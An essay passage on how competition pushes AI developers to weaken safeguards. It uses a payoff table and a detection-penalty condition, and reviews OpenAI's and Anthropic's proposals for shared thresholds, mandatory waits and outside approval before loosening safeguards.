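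The developers' best answer is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, because recruits tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic for its safety work. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that competing in this way also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

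The pressure is easiest to see with two developers. The numbers are invented, and each is the benefit to the developer making the choice.

| Its choice | If the rival keeps its safeguards | If the rival weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards | 3 | 0 |
| Weaken safeguards | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, weakening safeguards raises the developer's payoff by 1. But if both weaken their safeguards, each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 each would have had if both had kept them. A penalty F removes the incentive to weaken safeguards if d × F is greater than 1, where d is the probability that outsiders detect the weakening. The penalty must be more than 1.25 if the chance of detection is 80 percent, and more than 10 if the chance is 10 percent.

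Companies currently know little about each other's safeguards. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that Altman said he knew little about Anthropic's and supposed that Anthropic knew equally little about OpenAI's. It also says that OpenAI was bringing in outside evaluators, including METR. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. This should make violations more likely to be detected, but the evaluators need to be able to publish what they find, and someone has to impose penalties.

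OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses competition more openly than most such commitments do. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. If every developer followed this last condition, the most careful could lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful, but not below them.

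Both companies now want common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that its September pause hurt it competitively. It proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each in a series of ability thresholds. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. It wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. They probably also wouldn't have reflected most of what GPT-6 Astra gained from a better harness.

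Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training or release when the risks are unacceptable. He also proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build its successor. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The gap roughly indicates how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same, although Anthropic may also want to try a short wait first.

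A law could let AI developers tighten a safeguard at once but require them to publish their reasons and get an outside body's approval before loosening one. These requirements would sometimes delay a change that helps defenders, such as letting a company under attack use a model that normally refuses hacking requests. The law could allow temporary exceptions for those cases, which would expire unless the outside body renewed them.
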